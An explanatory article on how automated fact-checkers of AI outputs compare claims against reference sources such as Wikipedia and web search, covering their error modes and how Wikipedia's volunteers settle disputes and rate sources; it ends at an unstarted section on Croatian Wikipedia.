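# Who maintains the reference truth that automated fact-checkers of AI outputs rely on

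## What an automated fact-checker compares a claim with

An automated fact-checker is a program that splits an AI model's answer into separate claims, looks up evidence for each one and gives each a verdict. Developers use these programs to measure how often a model makes things up, to reward accurate answers during training, and to catch errors before a user reads them. A verification layer is any such check in the training, testing or use of an AI system.

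An automated fact-checker compares a claim with a reference, which is a body of text, data or past verdicts that its developers have decided to treat as true, such as an encyclopedia, the results of a web search, or a list of answers written by experts. Every reference has a maintainer, the person, group, institution or program that decides what it contains and when it changes. Volunteers maintain Wikipedia, and panels of physicians maintain clinical guidelines. Some references have had no active maintainer since their release. Because fact-checkers have no direct access to the facts, any error that a maintainer makes or leaves in place passes into the verdicts of every fact-checker that uses the reference.

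The basic design of automated fact-checkers is older than chatbots. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) traces it to early work on misinformation, which set out three steps that researchers still follow: identify a claim, retrieve evidence, and produce a verdict. To check long answers from language models, researchers added a step that splits a paragraph into checkable pieces and another that combines the verdicts.

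### One answer, from text to score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) supplied both in *FACTSCORE*. They asked models to write short biographies because biographical statements are specific and seldom a matter of opinion. In one biography, a model wrote that the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared in various TV shows, including ASAP (All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party), Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera, and Maalaala Mo Kaya.

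The first step breaks the sentence into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. This sentence yields eight. Four are that Garcia has appeared in various TV shows, that she has appeared in ASAP, that ASAP stands for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party, and that ASAP is a TV show. The other four are that Garcia appeared in each of the other two programmes and that each is a TV show.

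FActScore next retrieves text to compare with the claim. Its reference is a snapshot, or fixed copy, of English Wikipedia as it stood on 1 April 2023. The program splits the pages into passages of at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), then selects the five that best match the claim, using only the page about the subject of the biography. A second language model receives those passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and its reply becomes the verdict. Min and colleagues also had people do the same job by hand, and those people labelled the claims in the Garcia sentence. They marked four claims "supported" and her appearances in the second and third programmes "not supported". They marked the two claims that those programmes are TV shows "irrelevant", since those claims matter only if she was in the programmes.

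The last step is arithmetic. For an answer *y* with *n* atomic claims and a chosen source *C*,

f(y) = (1/n) × Σ s(a),

where the sum runs over the claims, and s(a) is 1 if *C* supports claim *a* and 0 if it does not. A model's FActScore is the average of f over all the prompts it does not decline to answer. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator of the published scores, so the Garcia sentence earns 4 out of 8. On full biographies, with people doing the labelling, the ChatGPT of early 2023 scored 58.3%.

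The formula rests on three assumptions that Min and colleagues state: nobody could reasonably debate whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. None of these always holds. When two of their annotators disagreed about a claim, about 70% of the time the cause was a real ambiguity in what counts as support. The text of the Wikipedia page on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave 2009 as the year he took up an ambassadorship, while its table gave 2008. Later researchers have measured such contradictions across the encyclopedia. Claims also differ in importance. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,913 claims from model answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly. All six fact-checking models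 they tested did worse on that quarter than on the supplementary material, so an unweighted average hides their weakness on the claims where errors do most harm.

### Supported and true

FActScore measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues reasoned that, because sources conflict, it is cleaner to ask whether a source that users trust supports a claim than to ask whether the claim is true in a global sense.

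A reference source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. Wikipedia had an article titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", which clearly supported the claim that Fischer was an inventor. But Fischer was known for the metal detector, which Alexander Graham Bell had invented in 1881 and Fischer later commercialized. In another case, ChatGPT stated that the campaigner Hibo Wardere had published a memoir called *Cut*. Wikipedia did not mention the book, so the claim counted as unsupported, even though Google Books lists it.

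The Wardere case is a false alarm, a true claim that the checker marks as wrong or unsupported. To see how common these were, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three. One flag in ten is a useful first estimate, though the sample is very small and web pages can be wrong too. The estimate also dates from a time when models made a great many real errors for a checker to find.

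### Wikipedia, Google, or one after the other

FActScore's reputation rests on two results. Its human annotators, who used English Wikipedia, agreed with each other on 96%, 90% and 88% of claims for the three models studied. The automated version came within two percentage points of the human score when the best variant was used for each model. In that overall score, a claim wrongly passed cancels out a claim wrongly flagged, and the program did much worse on single claims. The best variant's F1 score for finding unsupported claims (a measure that combines how many it catches with how many of its catches are right, with 100 being perfect) ranged from 87.5 on the weakest model's biographies to 65.8 on those of PerplexityAI, which had a search engine and made fewer errors.

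SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. It also checks atomic claims, but against Google search results instead of an encyclopedia. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The program rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the prompt. For each remaining claim, it writes a query and sends it to Google, by default five times, before it gives a verdict.

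It was unclear at first how much the change of reference mattered. *FactAlign* (2024), a project to train models for factual accuracy, replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia retriever to save money and reported very little effect. The number of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's own count, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. But these correlations only compare counts, and two checkers can flag the same number of claims in an answer without flagging the same claims.

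Zhao and colleagues compared the methods claim by claim. Three annotators with access to the whole internet judged 786 atomic claims from biographies, and their majority vote served as the truth. The researchers then ran FActScore, SAFE and their own method, BAFE, which first checks claims against a Wikipedia page and sends only those it finds unsupported there to a single Google search.

| Method | Reference | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
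|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | one Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | Google, five searches per claim | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore did poorly partly because it could check only one Wikipedia page, while the annotators grading it could use the open web. For example, a model's biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore wrongly flagged the claim because that fact is on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. This was a retrieval error, which a better-maintained encyclopedia would not have fixed. SAFE's result is more surprising, since it had five times as many searches as BAFE and did worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to search snippets, which often lack context and sometimes mislead, whereas an encyclopedia page gives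 a full picture of its subject. They were testing their own system on one kind of text, but the result suggests that a curated reference with a fallback can work better than a much larger uncurated one.

Human labelers don't always agree with each other. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labeled 200 claims from the FActScore data and agreed on 73%. A small OpenAI model agreed with each of them slightly more often than they agreed with each other. A checker that matches people 89% of the time is therefore close to the limit of what such a comparison can detect.

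FActScore and SAFE are mostly no longer used, though AI labs still use their prompts and vocabulary. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a procedure in which one model lists all the relevant claims in an answer, and copies of the same model take them in batches of ten, browse the web, and mark each one true, false or unsure. On answers to real ChatGPT users, a similar grader agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. OpenAI staff inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to have caught errors that the people missed. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the grader is still a language model with web access, so it compares claims with whatever the web contains on the day of the test.

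### Kinds of reference and who maintains them

| Kind | Example | Who maintains it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | the 2023 copy of English Wikipedia in FActScore | volunteers wrote the text; the checker's developers chose the date | when the developers swap in a newer copy |
| Live search | Google results in SAFE | website owners write the pages; the search company ranks them | continuously |
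| Knowledge graph | Wikidata, a database of linked facts such as a person and an occupation | volunteer editors and their scripts | with every edit |
| Official guidance | a health ministry's web page, a clinical guideline | agency staff and expert panels | when the body issues a revision |
| Published fact-checks | a news organization's verdict on a rumour | journalists and their editors | when an editor corrects the article |
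| Answer key | the fixed expert labels that come with a benchmark | the benchmark's authors and the annotators they hire | rarely, after release |

Working systems often combine several of these. The medical checker in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) first compares claims with an answer key, the explanation that a human expert wrote for each exam case. It then checks any claims the explanation leaves open against a fixed library of 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026), the developers gave a fact-checking agent a handbook that ranks source reliability in four tiers and sets rules for using earlier fact-checks. Whoever writes such a ranking also becomes a maintainer of the reference truth, because the ranking determines which source prevails when two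 disagree.

Niwa and colleagues wanted evidence only from sources that an outside institution had vetted, so they compiled a list of 1,397 permitted web domains in four groups. The first group is government bodies and universities, which the Japanese domain registry verifies before issuing them addresses ending in go.jp or ac.jp. The second is 73 media organizations that the national newspaper association vouches for. The third is companies that are subject to stock exchange listing rules, whose domains the researchers collected from Wikipedia. The fourth is sites that Japanese Wikipedia articles on politics, disasters and similar topics cite at least twice, which the researchers included assuming that Wikipedia's editors had already screened them. They left out two fact-checking sites because an article there might give the model the verdict it was supposed to work out. The design is careful,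 but two of the four groups still depend on Wikipedia's volunteers.

### Four ways a reference goes wrong

A reference is stale when it was once correct and no longer is, because the world or the evidence has changed. In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), Jiang, Chang and colleagues checked five popular answer keys for stale answers. One key, published in May 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong. The researchers picked out the questions whose answers can change over time and used a program to search the web for the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to those questions no longer matched. Between 17% and 24% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to them were up to date but marked wrong. The search program was right only about 90% of the time, so some of the apparent mismatches are its errors. The kind of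 question matters more than the age of the key, as the worst and the best of the five keys both date from 2019.

A stale reference can also lead a model that reads it to give outdated answers. BoolQ, the worst of the five, supplies a passage with each question. When one of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested answered from memory, its answers matched current facts slightly more often than the old answer key. When it also had the passage, its answers matched the old key more often, by 12 percentage points.

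Niwa and colleagues attach a date to every label. They label the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee "refuted" as of 15 February 2026, based on a page stating that users currently pay nothing. If Japan introduces a charge, the label will still be correct for its date, and readers will be able to see that it needs rechecking. They found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change in this way. Their labels cost about $7.50 per claim, so relabelling the whole set would cost about $14,000, which may be one reason why people who write answer keys so seldom do it. Replacing old evidence with the results of a fresh search costs less, but the new evidence isn't always better. When *CAAFC* (2026) had three models compare a dataset's stored evidence with new Google results on 138 claims that the models had wrongly rejected, a majority chose the stored evidence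 in 37 cases. Some of those claims depended on internal company information that no search would find.

A reference is contested when informed parties or recognized authorities dispute its contents. A newer copy does not help, because the dispute is current. The verdict depends on a rule that the developers wrote in advance, so three tools can give the same answer three different scores, even when they check it against the same evidence. The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) flags a statement as a factual error whenever sources conflict or none are found, and leaves the user to resolve it. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a third verdict, "undecidable", and counts it as half an error. FActScore counts a claim as a full error if the source does not address it.

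A reference is biased when its errors and gaps fall more heavily on some subjects or viewpoints than on others, which can happen even if every sentence in it is accurate. ChatGPT's FActScore dropped from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. Most of that drop probably reflects the model's limited information about obscure people, but the Wardere memoir shows that Wikipedia's thin coverage of them adds to it. A list of approved domains can also be biased. When the permitted evidence about a product is mainly the manufacturer's website, the manufacturer's view has an advantage, with or without listing rules.

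A reference is captured when a group controls it and uses it for the group's own ends, against the reference's stated rules, as administrators did on the Croatian Wikipedia. Bias can develop without such a group, through thousands of honest choices about what to write. Reporting an error in a captured reference achieves little, because the people who would normally handle the complaint are the ones who put the error there. A fact-checker's output doesn't show whether the page behind a verdict is captured, biased or sound.

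### Why reference errors matter more as models improve

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true and 200 are false. The reference is wrong on 3% of the claims in each group, and the checker reads it perfectly. The checker then wrongly flags 24 of the true claims. It catches 194 of the false claims and passes the other 6, because the reference contains the same mistakes. Of the 218 flags, 24 (11%) are false alarms, so most flags deserve a reviewer's attention.

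If the model is right 98% of the time and the reference is unchanged, 980 of 1,000 claims are true. The checker wrongly flags 3% of those, or 29.4, and catches 19.4 of the 20 false claims. About 60% of its 48.8 flags are therefore false alarms.

| Model is right | False alarms | Real errors caught | False alarms as a share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24.0 | 194.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 27.0 | 97.0 | 22% |
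| 97% | 29.1 | 29.1 | 50% |
| 98% | 29.4 | 19.4 | 60% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 9.7 | 75% |

The number of false alarms hardly moves. What shrinks is the supply of real errors. If *p* is the share of the model's claims that are true and *e* the share on which the reference is wrong, the fraction of flags that are false alarms is

pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)),

which passes one half exactly when p = 1 − e. Once the model is more accurate than the reference, most of the checker's objections are mistaken. If developers train the model on those verdicts, more than half of the corrections push it away from the truth.

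Models have reached this range, at least on easy material. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was 98.1% accurate when writing 100-word descriptions of well-documented topics. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 card, shows that between 0.7% and 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong on three sets of public test prompts. On real ChatGPT traffic the error rate was higher, at 4.5%, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor in ChatGPT on three sets of difficult prompts, and in September it reported a further substantial drop for GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users had flagged.

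The 3% is illustrative, and the calculation makes three other assumptions. It assumes that the checker never misreads a page, but real checkers do, which adds false alarms. It also assumes that the reference covers every claim. Gaps would add more false alarms if the checker fails claims the reference doesn't cover. Finally, it assumes that when the reference and the model are both wrong, they give the same answer. In practice their answers might differ, and the checker would then flag the claim, but dropping this assumption only changes 60% to 59.5%.

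The calculation assumes that the reference's errors are independent of the model's, so the reference is wrong equally often on the model's true claims and its false ones. If so, the checker can never flag fewer claims than the reference gets wrong, and a measured error rate of 1.0% means that the reference was wrong on at most 1% of those claims. A reference error rate of 3% would therefore be too pessimistic for biographies checked against the open web. Even so, if the reference is wrong on 0.5% of claims and the checker flags 1.0%, about half of the flags are false alarms.

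Independence is also doubtful here, because the model and its grader were browsing the same web. In OpenAI's companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, gpt-5-thinking has an error rate of 3.7% on the biography prompts, compared with 1.0% with browsing on. Much of that improvement is surely real, since looking things up works, but some of it may come from the model repeating pages that the grader then consults. In the extreme case, a model is right on 98% of 1,000 claims, and its 20 errors all fall among the reference's 30. The checker passes all 20 and flags only the 10 claims on which the model is right and the reference is wrong, so the measured error rate is 1%.

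## English Wikipedia: how volunteers settle what an article says

FActScore and BAFE both check claims against English Wikipedia, where almost anyone can change an article. Nearly 250,000 volunteers contribute to Wikipedia each month, according to DT Next's *Editing ban*. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit that runs the servers and raises the money, leaves the text of articles to these volunteers. No chief editor approves the text, so whether a disputed sentence stays depends on who joins the argument.

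### From objection to decision

If an editor adds to a politician's article that she became an ambassador in 2009 and a second editor doubts it, Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires the first editor to cite a published, reliable source that directly supports the date, even if that editor is sure of it. The second editor may delete an uncited sentence or tag it "citation needed", and should delete it at once if it is contentious and about a living person. Once someone supplies a source in good faith, anyone who still wants the sentence removed must name a specific problem, such as that the source is unreliable or doesn't contain the date.

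Wikipedia therefore has the same limit as FActScore: its editors test whether a published source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

When reliable sources disagree, the neutral point of view policy requires editors to describe the disagreement without taking sides, attribute each position to the people who hold it, and give each one space in rough proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. They may leave out the views of tiny minorities.

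The two editors first argue on the talk page, the discussion page attached to every article. If they can't agree, they can take the question to a noticeboard or open a request for comment, which invites other editors and normally runs for 30 days. Someone who took no part then reads the discussion and writes a closing statement. Closers are meant to weigh arguments by their basis in policy, not just count votes, and Wikipedia's essay *Advice on closing discussions* offers guidance. The essay is only advice, though, and two careful closers could interpret the same long discussion differently.

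If editors keep reversing each other's changes during this process, an administrator, a volunteer with extra technical powers, can protect the page. Light protection prevents unregistered users and very new accounts from editing, and full protection allows only administrators to edit. On articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, editors need an account at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits.

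The last resort is the Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers that other editors elect. It rules on editors' conduct, and can ban an editor or impose special restrictions on a subject. It does not rule on facts, such as whether the ambassador took office in 2008 or 2009, and nobody else on English Wikipedia has that job either.

### The list of source ratings

Many disputes depend on whether a particular newspaper or website is reliable. In 2018, editors began collecting the results of these arguments in a list of "perennial sources" so that they wouldn't have to repeat the arguments.

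| Rating | What it means for an editor | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | normally fine to cite within its field | The Wall Street Journal, The Guardian |
| No consensus | depends on the claim and the context | National Review, Salon |
| Generally unreliable | should normally not be cited, and never about a living person | The Daily Wire, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | generally prohibited, except for uncontroversial facts about the source itself | Daily Mail, Occupy Democrats |
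| Blacklisted | software blocks new links, usually because of spam or other abuse | Natural News, The Points Guy |

A source can get an entry on Wikipedia's perennial sources list after little discussion. According to the list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, editors generally expect either one uninterrupted request for comment on the reliable sources noticeboard or two "significant" discussions. A noticeboard discussion with the source's name in its heading can count as significant if only two people comment. The best-known ratings rest on far more discussion, but developers who copied the list into a fact-checker would treat them the same as ratings based on very little.

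According to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources, the software may warn registered users when they cite a source that editors have deprecated, and may automatically undo the edit when an unregistered user cites one. Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that the median lifespan of a citation fell by more than two-thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted its source.

Editors can also limit a rating to a period or a subject. They rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable before October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought it. They reached no consensus about the next two years, and they rate it generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. Niwa and colleagues' list of permitted domains has no such dates, so it treats a publisher's articles the same regardless of when they appeared.

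### The Anti-Defamation League, April to June 2024

In April 2024, editors opened a discussion about the reliability of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that tracks antisemitism and that many articles cited. They separately considered its coverage of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, its coverage of antisemitism, and its database of hate symbols.

The objectors pointed out that the ADL had changed its methods and now counted some pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents. They cited statements by its chief executive that ADL staff had criticized. They also objected to its use of a definition of antisemitism that critics say includes legitimate criticism of Israel. Other editors defended the ADL in every context. About 120 people took part over two months.

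When the discussion ended in June, editors rated the ADL generally unreliable on the conflict, including where the conflict overlaps with antisemitism. The administrator who assessed that part found substantial evidence that the ADL had acted as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and had published misinformation without retracting it. Editors found the ADL roughly reliable on antisemitism unconnected to Israel or Zionism. They accepted the database as a source for a symbol's existence and simple facts about it, but not for the symbol's history.

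The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimize the organization, and more than 40 Jewish organizations criticized the decision. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it does not intervene in how the community classifies sources. The ADL had no board to appeal to, so the decision could change only if editors later reopened the question and reached a different consensus.

The decision about the ADL was narrower than headlines about a "ban" suggested. Anyone can read the arguments behind it, but programs that use Wikipedia don't receive them. If the ADL is the only publisher of some figure about protests, editors will probably leave the figure out, and a checker that rejects claims missing from Wikipedia will flag it. FActScore's copy of Wikipedia dates from April 2023, so it predates the decision and still contains whatever editors had cited to the ADL at the time.

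### Circular sourcing

The verifiability policy forbids editors to cite Wikipedia itself, websites that copy it, or publications that rely on it. The rule guards against a loop that can give an invented claim a citation. An editor adds an unsourced claim, and a journalist copies it without saying where it came from. Another editor notices that the claim has no citation, finds the journalist's article and cites it. The claim now meets the formal requirement for a citation, and later readers have little reason to doubt it.

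In 2008 an American student added a made-up nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers repeated it, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as the source. The nickname is harmless, but a false date or accusation could spread the same way.

The policy is hard to enforce because the newspaper doesn't disclose its source. An editor has to become suspicious, then compare the date of the newspaper article with the date the claim first appeared in Wikipedia. Wikipedia keeps every past version of a page, so the comparison is possible, but it takes time.

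Circular sourcing also makes a second reference less useful for catching Wikipedia's errors. BAFE searches Google only when Wikipedia doesn't support a claim, so it would accept the aardvark claim at the first step. A program that required both sources to agree would accept it too, because the search would find the newspapers. Language models add another route for circular sourcing, because they learn from Wikipedia and people now publish their output. Some web pages are published to be copied in this way, and editors have cited pages from the pro-Russian Pravda network in Wikipedia articles.

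### Contradictions inside the encyclopedia

The dispute process starts only when someone objects, and an editor who reads one article may never see that another contradicts it. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) gives the first systematic estimate of how often such contradictions occur.

One of their examples is the French title Duke of Châtellerault. A table in Wikipedia's article gave 1492 as the year the title was created, but the article's text gave 1515; 1492 was the year the first duke was born. A fact-checker that reads the table first will confirm the wrong date and not check the text.

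The Stanford researchers built CLAIRE, a program that takes an atomic claim from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia, using what it finds to choose its next search, for up to ten steps. It can also get help telling apart two people with the same name, or get an explanation of a technical term. It then gives the claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that something else in Wikipedia contradicts the claim, and shows the evidence to a person.

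To estimate how common contradictions are, the researchers drew 700 random claims from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44, and human reviewers confirmed 23 of those, or 3.3% of the sample, so almost half the flags were false alarms. The 99% confidence interval is 1.6% to 5.0%, which would mean between 38 million and 122 million contradicted facts across the encyclopedia.

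Semnani and colleagues describe the result as "at least 3.3%", because nobody checked the 656 claims that CLAIRE didn't flag, and some of them must have contradictions that it missed. That is fair for the sample, but a cautious lower bound for Wikipedia as a whole is 1.6%. They also report rates by subject, from 5.6% in mathematics to 17.7% in history. All the subject rates they discuss are well above the overall 3.3%, which is hard to reconcile with a single random sample, so the order of the subjects is more informative than the figures.

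The contradictions carry over into datasets that researchers build from Wikipedia. FEVEROUS is a collection of claims for testing fact-checkers, each labelled using Wikipedia's text and tables. Other evidence in Wikipedia contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported", so an annotator who had opened a different article could have labelled them "refuted". The figure was 4.0% for AmbigQA, a set of questions that were each meant to have only one answer. A fact-checker is marked wrong if it finds better evidence than the annotator did and contradicts the label.

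#### How well programs find them

The researchers next built a test for such programs, called WikiCollide. They took passages from 50,000 articles that editors have marked as especially important, split them into 89,300 claims and used a program to select the 1,880 most likely to have a contradiction. Annotators discarded claims that misstated the passage they came from, which left 955. Using CLAIRE's evidence, they found contradictions for 331 of these (34.7%). This share is not an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole, because the researchers deliberately selected suspicious claims.

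Of the contradictions, 54.7% were about numbers, and many of those were off by one, often in a year. Another 10.6% came from different definitions of the same term, where both statements may be defensible.

On the half of WikiCollide reserved for the final test, CLAIRE reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 75.1%. AUROC is the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen contradicted claim a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%, so CLAIRE ranks such a pair wrongly about one time in four. A much simpler program that searched once and then decided had an AUROC of 73.0%. CLAIRE's accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 59% for a program that called every claim consistent.

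These scores come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models would probably do better. The programs' typical mistakes were confusing people who shared a name, comparing facts from different periods, and treating a difference of opinion as a contradiction. The last mistake is a problem for Wikipedia because its neutrality policy tells editors to report opposing opinions side by side. A fact-checker that misses the words "Smith argues that" may treat Smith's opinion as a statement of fact.

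Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions with the program CLAIRE than with other tools of their choice, which could include search engines and chatbots. Each editor spent 30 minutes on one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another without it. The group was small, and the researchers had chosen articles that they knew contained several contradictions.

#### From contradictions to errors

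It is tempting to read 3.3% as Wikipedia's error rate, but the two can differ in either direction. If one article says 1492 and another says 1515, both statements count as contradicted, though only one is wrong. Meanwhile a false statement that appears in a single article, with nothing elsewhere to contradict it, doesn't count at all. Let *c* be the share of facts that something else in Wikipedia contradicts, *w* the share of those that are wrong, and *u* the share of all the other facts that are wrong. Then

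error rate = c × w + (1 − c) × u.

Semnani and colleagues measured only *c*. If half of the contradicted facts are wrong and all the others are right, the error rate is 1.65%. If 2% of the others are wrong too, the rate is about 3.6%. To find *u*, someone would have to check a random sample of facts against outside sources that hadn't copied from Wikipedia.

The contradiction rate does matter directly to fact-checkers in one respect, because the verdict on a contradicted claim depends on which passage the program happens to retrieve. Two programs that use the same copy of Wikipedia can therefore disagree even if neither misreads it.

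### The dispute over political bias

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia in 2001 and has criticized it for years, believes its neutrality policy has changed. In his *Nine Theses*, he quotes his January 2002 draft of the policy, which said articles should represent all sides of a dispute fairly and not even hint that one side was right. Under the current version, articles should present significant views in proportion, and only those that reliable sources have published.

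The source ratings matter politically largely because of that difference. If editors weigh views by their prominence in reliable sources, the people who decide which sources are reliable also influence how much space each view gets. The Media Research Center, an American conservative group, says the list amounts to a blacklist of right-leaning outlets, and *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC* (Olohan, 2025) repeats the charge. Fox News is the usual example. Editors judged it biased but generally reliable in 2010, dropped that rating for politics and science in 2020, and by June 2024 had rated it generally unreliable on both.

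Editors reply that they rate sources on accuracy, not opinion. Under the verifiability policy, a source does not have to be neutral. In the Fox News case, they cited its coverage of COVID-19 and climate change, and its false reports that some British cities had "no-go zones" for non-Muslims. They have also deprecated left-wing outlets such as Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone, and they rate The Wall Street Journal and The Daily Telegraph, which have conservative opinion pages, as generally reliable.

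Neither a few examples on each side nor a full count can settle this. If editors had rejected twice as many right-wing outlets as left-wing ones, that could mean that the editors were biased or that more of the right-wing outlets had published false stories. A direct test would check a random sample of factual claims from outlets with different ratings, without revealing which outlet each came from, and compare the error rates with the ratings. The research on the list has mostly measured its effects. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argued in 2023 that the ratings made Wikipedia firmly opposed to pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and gave it a reputation for leaning liberal in American politics. He also found that many editors on the losing side of these arguments had left. Their departure matters whoever was right, because the editors who stayed decide the next consensus.

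#### The ban on Sanger

In June 2026 Sanger proposed a WikiProject, an organized group of editors, to bring what he called intellectual diversity to Wikipedia. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* reports that while editors were debating whether to approve it, he posted a link to the debate for his 91,000 followers on X. Editors consider recruiting sympathetic outsiders to a discussion canvassing, which the rules forbid. An administrator had warned him about similar behaviour two months earlier.

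On 22 June, after a discussion among editors, an administrator declared a clear consensus to ban Sanger. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reproduces the reasons. Editors agreed that he had canvassed and was not there to build the encyclopedia, and many feared that he was calling for people to expose the identities of anonymous administrators. Someone banned him before the required 72 hours of discussion were over, the ban was briefly lifted, and a second administrator restored it about ten hours later. In the comments, one editor argued that a reprimand and a short block would have been enough, and another said he had voted for the ban because Sanger's threats to editors were credible.

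Sanger denies canvassing, according to *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* (Bandler, 2026). He told 404 Media that a "mob" had removed him in a process with no formal charges and no separation between prosecutor and judge. He is right that Wikipedia's process isn't built like a court. A ban for recruiting voters is not evidence for or against his claim about bias. The rule he was accused of breaking protects the reference from capture by organized groups, since anyone with 91,000 followers could otherwise change a decision that depends on who turns up. The rule does little good if the administrators themselves are the organized group, as on the Croatian Wikipedia.

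#### Pressure from Congress

Members of the US Congress have also accused Wikipedia of bias. In August 2025 James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, and Nancy Mace, who chairs one of its subcommittees, sent the Wikimedia Foundation a letter of demands. Techdirt, a technology blog that strongly opposed the letter, described the demands as an attempt to unmask editors in *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025), and argued that Congress has no constitutional power to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. The Signpost (2026) counts Senator Ted Cruz among Wikipedia's prominent critics.

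Whether or not the complaints are justified, naming editors could change what they are willing to write. Repressive governments have gone much further and sent volunteer editors to penal colonies, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026). An editor who fears exposure may avoid a contested article and leave it to people who have less to lose or who agree with the government.

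### AI-written text, fewer readers and paying companies

In March 2026 English Wikipedia banned editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles. Editors may still use one to help with translation, or to polish their own text as long as it adds no content. A volunteer interviewed in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) described the aim as a "purely human-written corpus". Its rival Grokipedia, by contrast, is machine-written.

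The ban helps fact-checkers by keeping Wikipedia's errors more independent of the models' errors, though its supporters may not have had this in mind. How well this works depends on how well editors can recognize AI text, and models keep getting better at writing like people.

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, has defended keeping AI out of the articles because it still makes things up. In June 2026 he said the problem had lessened but was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). By then the best models made few errors on well-documented subjects, so the argument from independence may last longer than the argument from accuracy. Wales does think AI agents could alert editors to news on obscure subjects, which might reduce the number of stale articles. CLAIRE splits the work in the same way, with a program finding possible problems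 and a person deciding what to do about them.

AI products that rely on Wikipedia also give people less reason to visit it. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the same interview, says human traffic has fallen by 8% while visits by AI bots have grown. Wales called the fall significant but not catastrophic, since the site relies on donations rather than advertising. But the donations come from readers, and so do new editors, when readers notice a mistake and decide to fix it. Someone who gets the ambassador's wrong starting date from a chatbot can't correct the article from there.

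Bots also cost Wikipedia money, because it needs servers to answer their millions of requests. Wales wants AI companies to pay their "fair share" and said that Wikipedia had signed agreements with several large technology companies. It has also started to block some of those that behave badly. The money helps keep the servers running but doesn't pay anyone to check facts. Volunteers still do that work for free, even for the companies that now depend most heavily on Wikipedia's accuracy.

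## Croatian Wikipedia: a reference taken over by its administrators

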